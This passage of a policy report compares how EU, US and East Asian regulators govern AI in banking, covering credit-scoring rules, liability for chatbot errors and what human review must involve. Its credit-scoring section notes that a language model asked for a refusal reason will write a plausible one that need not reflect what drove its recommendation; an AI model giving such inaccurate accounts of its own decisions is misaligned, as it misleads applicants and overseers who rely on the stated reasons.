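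Annex III of the act lists high-risk uses, including AI that evaluates a person's creditworthiness or sets their credit score. According to the act's preamble, this use is high-risk because such a system can determine whether somebody gets a loan, housing, electricity or a phone line, and can repeat old patterns of discrimination.

The entry covers only natural persons, so a tool that drafts credit memos about companies is outside it. It also excludes AI that detects financial fraud. The tool must meet the act's definition of AI, which leaves out software that only follows rules people wrote by hand. According to Advisense, the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that coordinates banking supervision, has said that credit models mixing traditional statistics with machine learning need case-by-case assessment.

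The act has an exception for preparatory work, but it does not apply when a system profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates matters such as their economic situation. A bank might argue that a language model that only summarises an applicant's payslips does preparatory work, but doing this for a lending decision looks very much like profiling. A European bank therefore has a clearer answer than a Korean one, which would find the same tool hard to classify.

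Most bank chatbots are limited-risk. Customers must know that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and the act requires little else. It imposes hardly any duties for an internal document assistant. MAS expects a bank to grade every use of AI, so a bank in Singapore may do more paperwork for its document summariser than a bank in Germany does.

### The dates now in force

The high-risk duties for Annex III uses were originally due on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them as part of a wider package, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It did so partly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. The amendment became law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital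 AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

| Applies from | Duty | What it means for a bank |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on unacceptable uses | No social scoring of customers |
| 2 August 2026 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Most customer chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks on the output of generative systems already on the market | Mostly a job for suppliers |
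| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses | Credit scoring of individuals |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products | Rarely affects banks |

*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the December 2027 date for all of Annex III. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the deferred uses.

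A system that a bank puts into service before that date is exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design later changes significantly. Lenders therefore have some reason to launch a scoring tool in the autumn of 2027 and then leave it unchanged, which is a poor way to run a model because the pool of loan applicants keeps changing.

In the meantime, applicants have some protection under data protection law. Since 20 November 2026, the EU's revised consumer credit rules have also let borrowers ask for an explanation and for a person to be involved when a lender assesses them automatically.

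### Credit for rules that banks already follow

The EU's AI Act requires a company that builds a high-risk AI system to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and documenting the AI. A bank that builds such a system is treated as meeting most of this requirement if it follows the internal governance rules that EU law already sets for financial firms. The bank must still set up risk management for the AI system itself, monitor it after launch and report serious incidents.

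Compliance with existing banking rules also counts toward a bank's duty to monitor a system supplied by someone else, and the bank can keep the required logs with its ordinary banking records. It does not count toward the requirements on training data quality, or toward the assessment of effects on applicants' fundamental rights that a lender must complete before first using the system.

During 2025 the EBA compared the act's high-risk requirements with banking and payments law. It found no significant contradictions and called the act complementary, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA factsheet on implications of EU AI Act* (2025). Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector* reports that the EBA also saw no immediate need for new or revised guidelines. In a follow-up letter to the Commission, the EBA focused on credit scoring and acknowledged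 that some requirements overlap, though the act has exemptions and other ways to deal with this (A&O Shearman, *EBA letter on outcome of EBA's EU AI Act mapping exercise*, 2025).

The finding of no contradictions means that a bank can obey both sets of rules, but it may still do some of the work twice. In 2026 and 2027, the EBA plans to promote a common approach among the national authorities that will enforce the act in finance. If those authorities interpret the act differently, a bank lending in several countries will lose some of the benefit of a single rulebook.

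### The American case for leaving room

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026) that rules written for one technology can do harm when supervisors stretch them to fit another. She gave the speech ten days after the American agencies narrowed their guidance on models. Over the years, she said, supervisors had applied the old guidance beyond its original purpose.

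That guidance dated from 2011 and expected banks, among other things, to compare a model's outputs with actual results, which do not exist for a meeting summary. A bank that had to validate its summariser the way it validates a loss forecast might spend months on the task or drop the tool. Small banks would be more likely to drop it, and Bowman wants them to have room to manage AI in ways that suit their size. She would judge a tool by whether it does material work, how many employees have access to it, and whether it directly affects customers, as in credit decisions.

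Agencies can also rewrite guidance without going through a legislature, while the EU needed eight months to move a deadline. But this flexibility helps only when regulators use it, and the American agencies left their 2011 guidance in place for 15 years.

The argument is persuasive about the old guidance, but it better supports writing new guidance suited to generative AI than leaving generative AI out.

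### What the agencies changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 26-2 after the Federal Reserve's letter number. It replaced the 2011 guidance. The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models and the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

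SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into numerical estimates. A bank should match the strictness of its testing to the model's purpose and exposure, meaning how much business depends on the output. Independent experts should challenge the model and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to organisations with over $30 billion in assets, and the great majority of American banks are smaller than that.

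A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should use their existing risk management to choose controls for them. Machine-learning models that are neither generative nor agentic remain in scope, including ordinary AI credit-scoring models.

The more important change may be in the main text, where the agencies promise that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The American agencies gave up a power that MAS still has, for conventional models as well as new ones. They can still act on violations of law, and on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds an untested scorecard now has to show that the lack of testing is unsafe, unsound or illegal, because departing from SR 26-2 is no longer enough. The exclusion of generative tools from the guidance therefore matters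 less than the headlines suggested.

### Supervision without a rulebook

By June 2026, examiners had begun asking about AI during routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). The OCC wrote in its spring risk report that banks may consider using generative AI and AI agents more widely for "material financial decisions", and warned that these systems are hard to explain and validate, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

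On 4 November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework mainly for tools that SR 26-2 leaves out. Following an executive order, the framework uses the term "super intelligence" for what other regulators call AI. It covers uses such as credit decisions and customer service, and its 16 components include human review, testing, suppliers and recovery from failures.

The OCC suggests grading the risk of a use by what could go wrong, how much authority the system has and how closely people supervise it, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. A simple rules-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. ASIFMA's members wanted MAS to take a similar view of complexity.

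The framework mostly describes what banks "may" or "could" do, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that it sets no enforceable standards. Still, the framework shows banks what examiners may ask about. In its April bulletin on the model guidance, the OCC (2026) included federal branches of foreign banks in the term "banks", so an East Asian bank with such a branch should read both documents.

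State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. In September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI (Pape 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

The main weakness of this system is that federal examiners now find it hard to press their concerns with banks. On 27 August the OCC (2026) and the FDIC issued a final rule on unsafe or unsound practices and on "matters requiring attention", the formal notices that tell a bank to fix a problem. The OCC presented it as a way to concentrate on the most significant risks. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants the agencies to scrap such policies because they raise the bar for criticising banks and could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The criticism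 seems fair for problems that build slowly. An examiner who notices that nobody checks a chatbot's answers may not be able to show a significant risk until customers have lost money.

### Consumer credit law and the states

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in lending and gives refused applicants a right to know why. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender normally has 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal and must either give the specific main reasons or offer to supply them. Saying only that the applicant's score was too low is not enough.

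The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe" the factors the lender actually considered. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes federal consumer finance rules, applied this requirement to AI in its *Circular 2023-03* (2023). The bureau has since archived the circular, but the duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, which still apply.

Federal protection against unintended discrimination has become much weaker. A lending rule has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but disadvantages one group without good enough justification. The OCC (2025) stopped examining banks for disparate impact, though it still looks for disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race. The CFPB then removed the disparate-impact test from Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant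 Changes to Regulation B*. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the statute.

This matters more for AI than for human loan officers, because a model can learn to score applicants lower for a neighbourhood or spending pattern that closely follows race, even if nobody intends it and the data does not include race. The EU's duty to check training data for bias is meant to address this problem, and the US is looser on this point.

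State law fills part of the gap. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender, after alleging that its AI underwriting disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Colorado passed a law in 2024 on AI in important decisions, including lending, and in 2025 postponed its start to June 2026. The legislature kept reopening the law, so a bank that lends there should check the current text. In September 2026 state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system, and they want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

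### One scoring tool and one chatbot

Suppose a large bank lends to individuals in both the European Union and the United States. It uses a machine-learning tool to score loan applicants and a chatbot, built on a general-purpose model, to answer questions about fees and lost cards.

| Source of duties | Credit-scoring tool | Customer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| EU law in December 2026 | Consumer credit and data protection law, including a right to an explanation | Disclosure that it is AI, plus general consumer and data protection law |
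| EU law from 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties, including checks for bias, logs, human review and an assessment of effects on applicants' rights | No change |
| US federal guidance | SR 26-2 | The OCC's framework, since SR 26-2 excludes it |
| US federal law | Accurate reasons for refusal, and no disparate treatment | No unfair or deceptive practices |
| US state law | Varies, and may cover unintended discrimination | Varies; Utah requires disclosure if a customer clearly asks |

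Meeting the duty to give reasons takes some engineering. Say a bank approves applicants who score 640 or more, a typical successful applicant scores 700, and one applicant gets 610. The bank can estimate how much each input contributed to the 90-point difference. Irregular deposits might account for 45 points, a short credit history for 30 and high card balances for 15. In the US, the bank's letter should then name irregular deposits first. The bank cannot tick "insufficient income" on a standard form if income did not lower the score. Different ways of dividing up the difference can give different answers, so the bank also needs to be able to defend the method it chooses.

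If the bank replaces the scoring tool with a language model that reads bank statements and recommends refusal, the new tool falls outside SR 26-2. The applicant is still entitled to accurate reasons, which the bank can no longer calculate by adding up points. The model will write a plausible reason if asked, but the bank has no good way to confirm that this reason led to the recommendation. A careful lender would use the language model to extract figures from the documents and leave the decision to a scorecard whose reasons it can calculate. The EU's high-risk duties would apply to either design.

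The chatbot is lightly regulated only while it answers questions about fees and lost cards. If the bank lets it ask customers about their income and tell them whether they qualify for a loan, it is assessing creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use in the EU. In the US, a lender that evaluates a customer's information in response to an enquiry and turns the customer down has treated the enquiry as an application. The customer is then entitled to notice of the refusal and the reasons for it, even if they only asked a casual question in a chat window, and the bank must be able to retrieve the conversation.

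## Who answers when a bank's AI is wrong

A customer who loses money because a bank's AI was wrong nearly always has to claim against the bank. The regimes differ on whether the company that made the model has legal duties or is bound only by its contract with the bank. They also differ on whether the board, a named manager or the employee who used the tool answers to the regulator.

The EU goes furthest in putting legal duties on the AI's maker. South Korea's AI act also covers developers, and mainland China requires companies to file with the cyberspace authorities any models they offer to the public. Financial regulators in Singapore, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Japan and the United States mostly hold the bank responsible and leave it to settle matters with its supplier. Even in the EU, a customer who lost money through a bad answer would struggle to recover it from the maker.

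### Boards, managers and staff

MAS expects the board and senior management to oversee AI risk with clear accountabilities, which according to Tan includes setting the firm's risk appetite, policies and procedures. The HKMA's wording is broader. *Hong Kong issues generative AI guidelines to banks*, by Shen, quotes its expectation that boards and senior managers "remain accountable for all the GenAI-driven decisions and processes". A Hong Kong board is therefore responsible for a chatbot's wrong answer even if it oversaw the system well, while a Singapore board could have met MAS's expectation despite the error. In practice, supervisors in both cities would probably start by asking what the bank did to prevent the error.

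Taiwan's FSC divides responsibility into internal and external parts. Internally, a bank should define what each department answers for and assign either a senior executive with authority across departments or a designated committee to supervise AI. Externally, the bank should give people affected by a decision a way to ask about it and have it reviewed.

Korea's FSC holds that AI only assists people, which leaves final decisions, and the responsibility for them, with employees as well as executives, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Fully Support AX in Finance* (2026). The wording doesn't divide that responsibility between the two groups.

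| Place | Who answers inside the bank | Legal force and date | The model's maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Board and senior management | Guidelines, oversight part from 7 October 2027 | Bank stays accountable for third-party AI |
| Hong Kong | Board and senior management, for everything generative AI drives | Guidance, in force since August 2024 | Left to the contract |
| Taiwan | A senior executive or a committee, with duties set for each department | Voluntary guidelines, June 2024 | Written contract should set its responsibilities |
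| Japan | Whoever answers under existing law | No AI-specific rule for banks | Bank manages it as a contractor |
| South Korea | Employees and executives, for final decisions | Guidelines, 22 June 2026 | Some duties under the AI act |
| Mainland China | A committee the board designates, and the risk committee for high-risk uses | Guiding opinions, 18 June 2026 | Must file public models with the authorities |
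| European Union | The bank as an institution, with trained staff to oversee high-risk systems | Statute, high-risk duties for credit scoring from 2 December 2027 | Its own legal duties |
| United States | Whoever answers under existing law | No federal AI statute for banks | Mostly left to the contract |

Some places have separate rules for identifying the individual managers responsible for failures of all kinds, including AI failures. Under MAS guidelines on individual accountability issued in 2020, a firm should identify the senior managers responsible for its core functions. South Korea went further by changing its law, and since January 2025 its banks have had to file a "responsibility map" showing which executive answers for internal controls in each area. The Korean AI guidelines mention employees first, but a regulator investigating a faulty AI lending tool can use the map to find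 the responsible executive.

### Does a bank need an AI committee?

In its November 2025 draft, MAS proposed that a firm set up a dedicated committee, drawn from several departments, if its overall exposure to AI risk was material. ASIFMA's members "firmly" opposed a mandatory committee. They argued that most firms already had risk or cybersecurity committees and senior risk officers who could do the job, and that MAS seemed to want oversight across departments rather than a new body. Bird & Bird's summary of the draft supports that reading, since it refers to dedicated cross-functional oversight and doesn't describe a committee as mandatory.

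ASIFMA also said that a new committee would burden smaller firms. This point is weaker, because the draft asked for a committee only where the exposure was material. But MAS had not made clear what counted as material, so small firms could not be sure they were exempt, and ASIFMA asked for examples.

The other requests came mainly from international banks. They wanted committees at global or regional headquarters to count, and they wanted the senior risk officer to be a regional appointee who need not work in Singapore. Many of them build AI tools centrally, so a Singapore committee would be reviewing decisions already made in London or New York. But when a tool fails, MAS needs somebody who can switch it off for Singapore customers that afternoon, and a regional committee that meets every quarter can't do that.

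ASIFMA also thought the draft's list of board duties was too detailed. It proposed that the board set the tone, strategy and risk appetite and delegate the rest to its committees and senior managers, as most bank boards do. Too much delegation would leave directors answering for systems they had never discussed, so ASIFMA's support for training directors in AI is important.

Xinhua's list of the four key expectations in the final guidelines doesn't mention a committee. A list that short would probably omit such a detail, so its absence doesn't show that MAS dropped the proposal. A bank without an AI committee should read Section 3 of the final text before deciding it doesn't need one.

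Other regulators are divided. The NFRA requires a designated committee, while Taiwan's FSC accepts a senior executive instead. Korea's 2025 draft called for a top decision-making body, but the principle that replaced it is about executives' attention and clear roles. ASIFMA is mostly right. An existing risk committee is good enough if its written mandate covers AI, it has time for the subject and it can stop a tool from being used. Such a committee would be better than a new one without that power.

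### The employee who signs

Suppose a model drafts a credit memo with an invented profit figure, and a junior loan officer signs it. The officer can't see how the model works or what data it was trained on. But the signature is the only human act on file, so internal investigators will tend to examine only the officer's decision to sign.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. The paper's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, so it offers an analogy for banking rather than evidence about it.

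This risk is clearest in the Korean wording. If final decisions rest with "employees and executives", a bank under pressure can blame the employee. The responsibility map should limit that, because executives have their own legal duty to manage controls and can't meet it by blaming an employee.

When a bank uses generative AI from another company and can't know how it was trained, Taiwan's guidelines still require its staff to control the risk in the output objectively and professionally. That puts the burden on people who didn't build the model. But the FSC also wants banks to train those staff, let them raise doubts about a system, and make sure that critical systems give them enough information to make a meaningful decision. For systems that a bank builds or commissions, the FSC suggests simplifying or avoiding designs that the bank's own people can't explain, though no bank can apply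 this strictly to a large language model.

It is fair to hold employees responsible for AI errors only if they could have found them. An officer who had the borrower's accounts and time to read them, but skipped the check, has made an ordinary mistake. If the bank gave the officer sixty memos a day, the fault lies with whoever set the quota. Whether a reviewer can catch such errors even with enough time is a separate problem. Whenever a bank disciplines somebody over an AI error, regulators could help by asking which manager approved the tool and the workload.

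### Provider and deployer

The EU's AI Act splits duties between a provider, which develops an AI system or puts its own name on it, and a deployer, which uses the system in its work. The commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains that the provider of a high-risk system must, among other things, manage its risks, control data quality, write technical documentation and give deployers the information they need. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign oversight to trained staff and monitor the system in use. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System* notes that the original developer still has duties under both the AI Act and data protection law while somebody else operates the system.

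When a bank buys a finished credit-scoring system, the vendor answers to the authorities for how it built the system and the bank for how it uses it. The bank becomes the provider, and takes on the heavier duties, if it puts its name on the system or changes it substantially. The same happens if it builds its own scoring tool on a general-purpose model. The model's maker then has only lighter duties, such as giving documentation to companies that build on the model. Since most banks adapt models in this way, the statute divides responsibility between banks and vendors less than the two labels suggest.

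The argument for sharing responsibility with the model's maker is that only the maker can fix a fault in the model, so a law that punishes the bank alone puts pressure on a party that can't fix it. The argument for holding only the bank responsible is that it chose to use the model for this purpose and knows the customers, who then can't be sent back and forth between the two companies. Both arguments are good, since duties on the maker help prevent errors and a single responsible party helps people who have already lost money. The EU's system tries to do both.

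MAS leaves all responsibility with the bank, even when the AI is a third party's, CNA reported. ASIFMA wanted the guidelines to cover only AI that a firm buys directly, not AI that a supplier uses in its own work, and suggested further talks on how to allocate responsibility for the latter. The final scope appears to be broader than ASIFMA wanted.

### A chatbot misstates an early-repayment charge

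A customer has a $400,000 home loan with a charge of 1% of the balance if she repays within three years. She asks the bank's chatbot when the charge ends, and it wrongly says after two years. In month 30 she moves the loan to another bank, where a lower rate saves her $250 a month, and her old bank bills her $4,000. With the correct answer, she would have waited six months and avoided the charge. Moving early saved her $1,500, so the wrong answer cost her $2,500.

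She could argue that the answer was a promise, and if a court agrees, the bank must give up the whole $4,000. She could also argue that it was careless information. If the court accepts that instead, she gets $2,500, which puts her where she would be if the bank had told her the truth. The bank will reply that the written contract was correct and that a notice in the chat window warned that answers could contain mistakes.

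| Place | Where the customer goes after the bank rejects her complaint | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | The Financial Industry Disputes Resolution Centre, whose adjudicator's award binds the bank if she accepts it, or the courts | MAS can examine the bank's oversight and controls |
| Hong Kong | The Financial Dispute Resolution Centre, for mediation and then arbitration, or the courts | The HKMA can investigate but can't order compensation |
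| South Korea | Mediation at the FSS, or the courts | Korea's FSC and the FSS can inspect the bank and impose sanctions |
| European Union | A national ombudsman or similar body, or the courts | National authorities enforce lending and disclosure rules |
| United States | Court or arbitration, under the contract and state law | Federal agencies can act against deceptive practices and order refunds |

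Her position is probably strongest in South Korea. The Financial Consumer Protection Act requires a lender to explain a loan's important terms, including early-repayment fees, when a customer asks. If the lender breaks that duty, it has to prove that it was not at fault, whereas in most places the customer has to prove fault. The duty may not cover a question asked 30 months after signing. For a claim this small, the bank also can't go to court to escape mediation that is already under way.

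In Singapore and Hong Kong, she would argue that the bank carelessly gave her wrong information that it knew she would rely on. Both have statutes, based on English law, that let a court disregard an unreasonable disclaimer. A general warning that "answers may be inaccurate" seems a poor defence when the bank invited customers to ask about fees. Until October 2027, MAS can't fault the bank for failing to meet the new guidelines, though its older expectations on risk management apply.

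EU mortgage law may prevent the loss. When a lender learns that a borrower wants to repay early, it must promptly send them figures showing the cost, in writing or another lasting form. If the bank did this, she saw the $4,000 cost before she moved and her claim is weak. Otherwise she has a good claim, almost regardless of what the chatbot said. The AI Act adds little here beyond its disclosure duty. New EU product liability rules treat software as a product, for products sold from 9 December 2026, but they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial loss. She therefore still can't easily claim against the model's maker.

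In the United States, a materially misleading statement about a fee can be a deceptive practice under federal law whether a person or a program made it. The customer can't sue under that federal ban, so she would rely on state law and her contract, which may require arbitration and usually allows changes to its terms only by written amendment. A regulator is unlikely to act over one customer, but might if thousands got the same answer.

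It is harder to say who inside the bank answers to the regulator, since no employee checked or approved the reply. In Korea, the principle that people make the final decision does not settle this, because no person made one, and responsibility moves to the executive in charge of the channel. In Hong Kong, the board and senior managers were responsible all along. Taiwan's FSC lists customer-service systems that only improve service as an example of AI that may be lower-risk. That example is not binding, and a bank that relied on it too readily would have light controls on this chatbot.

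The bank's claim against its supplier depends on the contract, so it looks much the same in all five places. Suppliers' standard terms commonly disclaim accuracy and cap damages, so a bank that paid 1,000 customers $2,500 each would probably bear most of the $2.5 million. It would have no claim if the chatbot had correctly quoted an old fee schedule that the bank had left in its database. Taiwan's FSC advises banks to specify in the contract what recourse they have when something goes wrong, but large banks can negotiate this much more easily than small ones.

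### Rulings and penalties so far

There seems to be no widely reported ruling or penalty in any of these places over a bank's generative AI giving a customer a wrong answer. This is only weak evidence that such errors are rare, because a bank facing a $2,500 complaint has good reason to pay, and mediation is normally confidential.

The closest case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), heard by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, held that the passenger did not have to check one part of the website against another, and awarded him about C$812 including interest and fees. The decision does not bind even other Canadian courts, but its reasoning would apply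 easily to the early-repayment charge.

American regulators have similarly penalised companies for failures of older kinds of automation. In 2022 the CFPB fined Hello Digit, a savings app, $2.7 million after its algorithm moved customers' money at the wrong times and caused overdrafts the company had promised would not happen. Massachusetts also reached its settlement over AI underwriting with the lender, Earnest.

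In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading program had bought and sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program to decide whether its owner had knowingly exploited a mistake. That test works for a program that does only what its author specified, but it would be hard to apply to a language model, whose developers did not write or foresee any particular answer.

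In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score that lenders relied on heavily. Otherwise, the agency could have said that the lender made the decision, while the lender had no way to explain the score. The ruling gave applicants data protection rights against the company that produced the score, and it is the best sign so far that European courts will look beyond the bank to its suppliers. It is much less certain that they would do so for a general-purpose model that was not designed to score people.

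### What would settle it

Korean officials and researchers treat the question as open. The Asia Business Daily reported that Korea's FSC planned to review the scope of responsibility for AI agents that might one day recommend, sell and pay for products. On 12 November 2026, Song Min-kyu, vice president of the Korea Institute of Finance, said that banks adopting AI need to make clear who is responsible for accidents, according to 전자신문 (2026).

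The most useful evidence would be a record of who paid. If dispute centres marked complaints that involved AI and published anonymised outcomes, the data would show how often customers won, how long cases took, and whether disclaimers worked. Regulators could add how much banks recovered from suppliers. If banks recovered almost nothing even when the model was at fault, the case for imposing legal duties on model makers would be much stronger.

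Regulators could test how banks treat staff by using the disciplinary records they already see in serious cases to compare how often a bank punished the person who signed with how often it punished the executive who approved the tool. After October 2027, MAS will be able to compare how quickly similar banks with and without a committee noticed a faulty tool and turned it off.

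## What human review must consist of

Most of the regulators expect people to keep some control over generative AI, but few say how good a check has to be. Experiments suggest that people who check an AI tool's work miss many of its errors.

### Where the person stands

An employee can approve each output before anyone uses it, as when a loan officer reads and signs every credit memo. An employee can also watch a tool as it runs and step in when something goes wrong. Managers can set limits in advance on what the tool may do and let it run within them. Or the bank can have a second AI model check the first and pass the doubtful cases to a person.

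The FSB named all of these in the June 2026 draft of its practices for adopting AI.

| Kind of control | Name in the FSB's draft | The draft's example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each output | Human-in-the-loop | Approving a health insurance claim | Slow, and reviewers get tired |
| Watching and stepping in | Human-on-the-loop | A chatbot that alerts staff when a customer seems frustrated | Nobody acts unless something raises an alert |
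| Setting limits in advance | Human-in-command | Deciding how much autonomy an AI agent has | Misses harm that falls within the limits |
| AI checking AI | AI-in-the-loop | Staff responding to automated alerts | Both models may make the same mistake |

The draft also lists a kill switch, which can stop a system completely or hand its work back to people in stages, and "contestability", such as letting a customer appeal against a refused loan. A bank can add either one to any of the four controls.

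According to the draft, review is meaningful only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Banks are most likely to neglect the incentive. A loan officer may know how to read a borrower's accounts and have the power to send a memo back, but if sending it back means missing a daily quota, the officer will tend to sign it.

The final version of DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services*, dated 15 October 2026, is voluntary. It keeps human oversight as one of 12 practices and recommends supervising each use in proportion to its risk, complexity and autonomy.

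### When the customer wants a person

The HKMA has the region's clearest opt-out clause. In its August 2024 circular on generative AI, it expects banks, as far as possible, to let customers opt out and ask for a person to intervene. Where a bank can't offer that, it should give customers a way to have the AI's decision reviewed.

Letting customers opt out of a chatbot is easy because the bank already has a call centre. But a customer who leaves the chatbot may reach an employee who reads out a reply that the same model suggested, and the bank has to decide whether that customer has really opted out. A sensible test is whether the employee can look up the answer independently and give a different one.

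Taiwan's FSC asks firms to respect customers' choice of whether to use an AI service and to tell them about any alternative. Under Singapore's 2018 FEAT principles, people should have channels to appeal against decisions made with AI and request a review. Firms at the Japanese FSA's forum suggested letting customers choose between AI and staff, particularly when a service is new, and letting them switch to a person at any time.

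EU data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. A bank can make such a decision only in limited cases, for instance if a contract requires it or the customer explicitly agrees. In those two cases, the customer can still ask for a person to intervene and can contest the result. Mainland China's privacy law and South Korea's data protection law also give people a right to refuse some fully automated decisions.

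Rules that cover only solely automated decisions give a bank a reason to add a reviewer who does very little, because the rules then no longer apply. European data protection authorities anticipated this in their guidance, under which a token gesture doesn't count as human review and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The SCHUFA ruling closed a similar gap for credit scores.

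Opt-outs and appeals protect customers who suspect that something is wrong. The borrower whom the chatbot misinformed about her early-repayment charge had no reason to ask for a person, and a rejected applicant may not know that a model wrote the memo. The bank's own checks have to catch errors like these.

### What staff must do

South Korea's principle that AI only assists people is the broadest rule. Korea Economic Daily reported that the late-2025 draft also called for banks to define roles at each stage of a decision according to its importance and risk. Without that detail, a bank could satisfy the principle even if its officers approved every AI recommendation without studying it.

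The NFRA concentrates on high-risk uses, where banks need not only the shutdown conditions and manual fallback but also points at which a person can intervene. This requirement is more useful to a bank's engineers than the Korean principle because they can check whether a system has an intervention point, though they can't as easily check whether anyone uses it well.

In its circular, Hong Kong's HKMA expects a person to retain control over decisions in the early stages of a customer-facing tool. MAS listed human oversight among the life cycle controls in its November 2025 draft. Under MAS's approach to grading, an AI use scores lower on reliance if a person checks the output, so adding a nominal reviewer can reduce the controls on a tool without making it safer. A bank should have to show that its reviewers find errors before it lowers the tool's grade.

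Japan's FSA has no rule on human review, but its discussion paper describes what firms do. Most accept that they cannot eliminate invented answers, so they require a person to review the output. At some firms, staff who answer customers or sales agents with a model's help must judge the content themselves before using it. One firm was considering continuous monitoring by both people and software after launch.

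The EU's AI Act sets the most specific requirements for human review. The maker of a high-risk system must design it so that a person can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The act also requires reviewers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A bank using the system must assign reviewers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

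No general rule in the United States requires a person to review a bank's AI output. The OCC's November 2026 framework lets banks decide what form any review takes.

| Place | What people inside the bank do | Customer's route to a person | Legal force and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Review in proportion to risk | Channels for appeal and review | Guidelines, this part by 7 October 2028; principles of 2018 |
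| Hong Kong | Keep control in the early stages of customer-facing tools | Opt-out where possible, otherwise a review | Guidance, August 2024 |
| Taiwan | Supervise in proportion to risk | Choice, notice of alternatives, and review | Voluntary guidelines, June 2024 |
| Japan | Whatever the firm decides; most check credit memos | Switching to staff, as an example | Discussion paper, March 2026 |
| South Korea | Supervise AI and make final decisions | Right to refuse some fully automated decisions | Guidelines, 22 June 2026; statute for the right |
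| Mainland China | Intervene at set points in high-risk uses | Right to refuse some fully automated decisions | Guiding opinions, 18 June 2026; statute for the right |
| European Union | Oversee, override and stop high-risk systems | Right to human intervention in some automated decisions | Statutes; the AI Act's duty for credit scoring from 2 December 2027 |
| United States | Whatever the bank decides | No general federal right | Optional framework, November 2026 |

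### Whether reviewers catch the errors

In the experiment closest to lending, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre had 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany make lending or hiring decisions with an AI's advice. Some received advice from a system that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their review did not prevent the discrimination. This is unsurprising, since one applicant's file rarely shows that a system treats a whole group badly. The result is strong evidence that banks shouldn't rely on loan officers to find bias.

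An invented figure is different because the officer can compare it with the accounts. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) tested something similar with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. One task combined a spreadsheet with interview notes and was designed so that the model would tend to reach the wrong conclusion. About 84% of consultants working without AI got the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used it. Newer models would probably do better on that task, but the result shows how skilled people behave when a fluent answer is wrong.

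Training doesn't seem to fix this. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases with a language model's advice. Those who received correct advice throughout scored about 85%, while those who received deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73%. The trial was small and didn't use real patients, but the errors lowered the doctors' scores even though they knew about the technology's faults.

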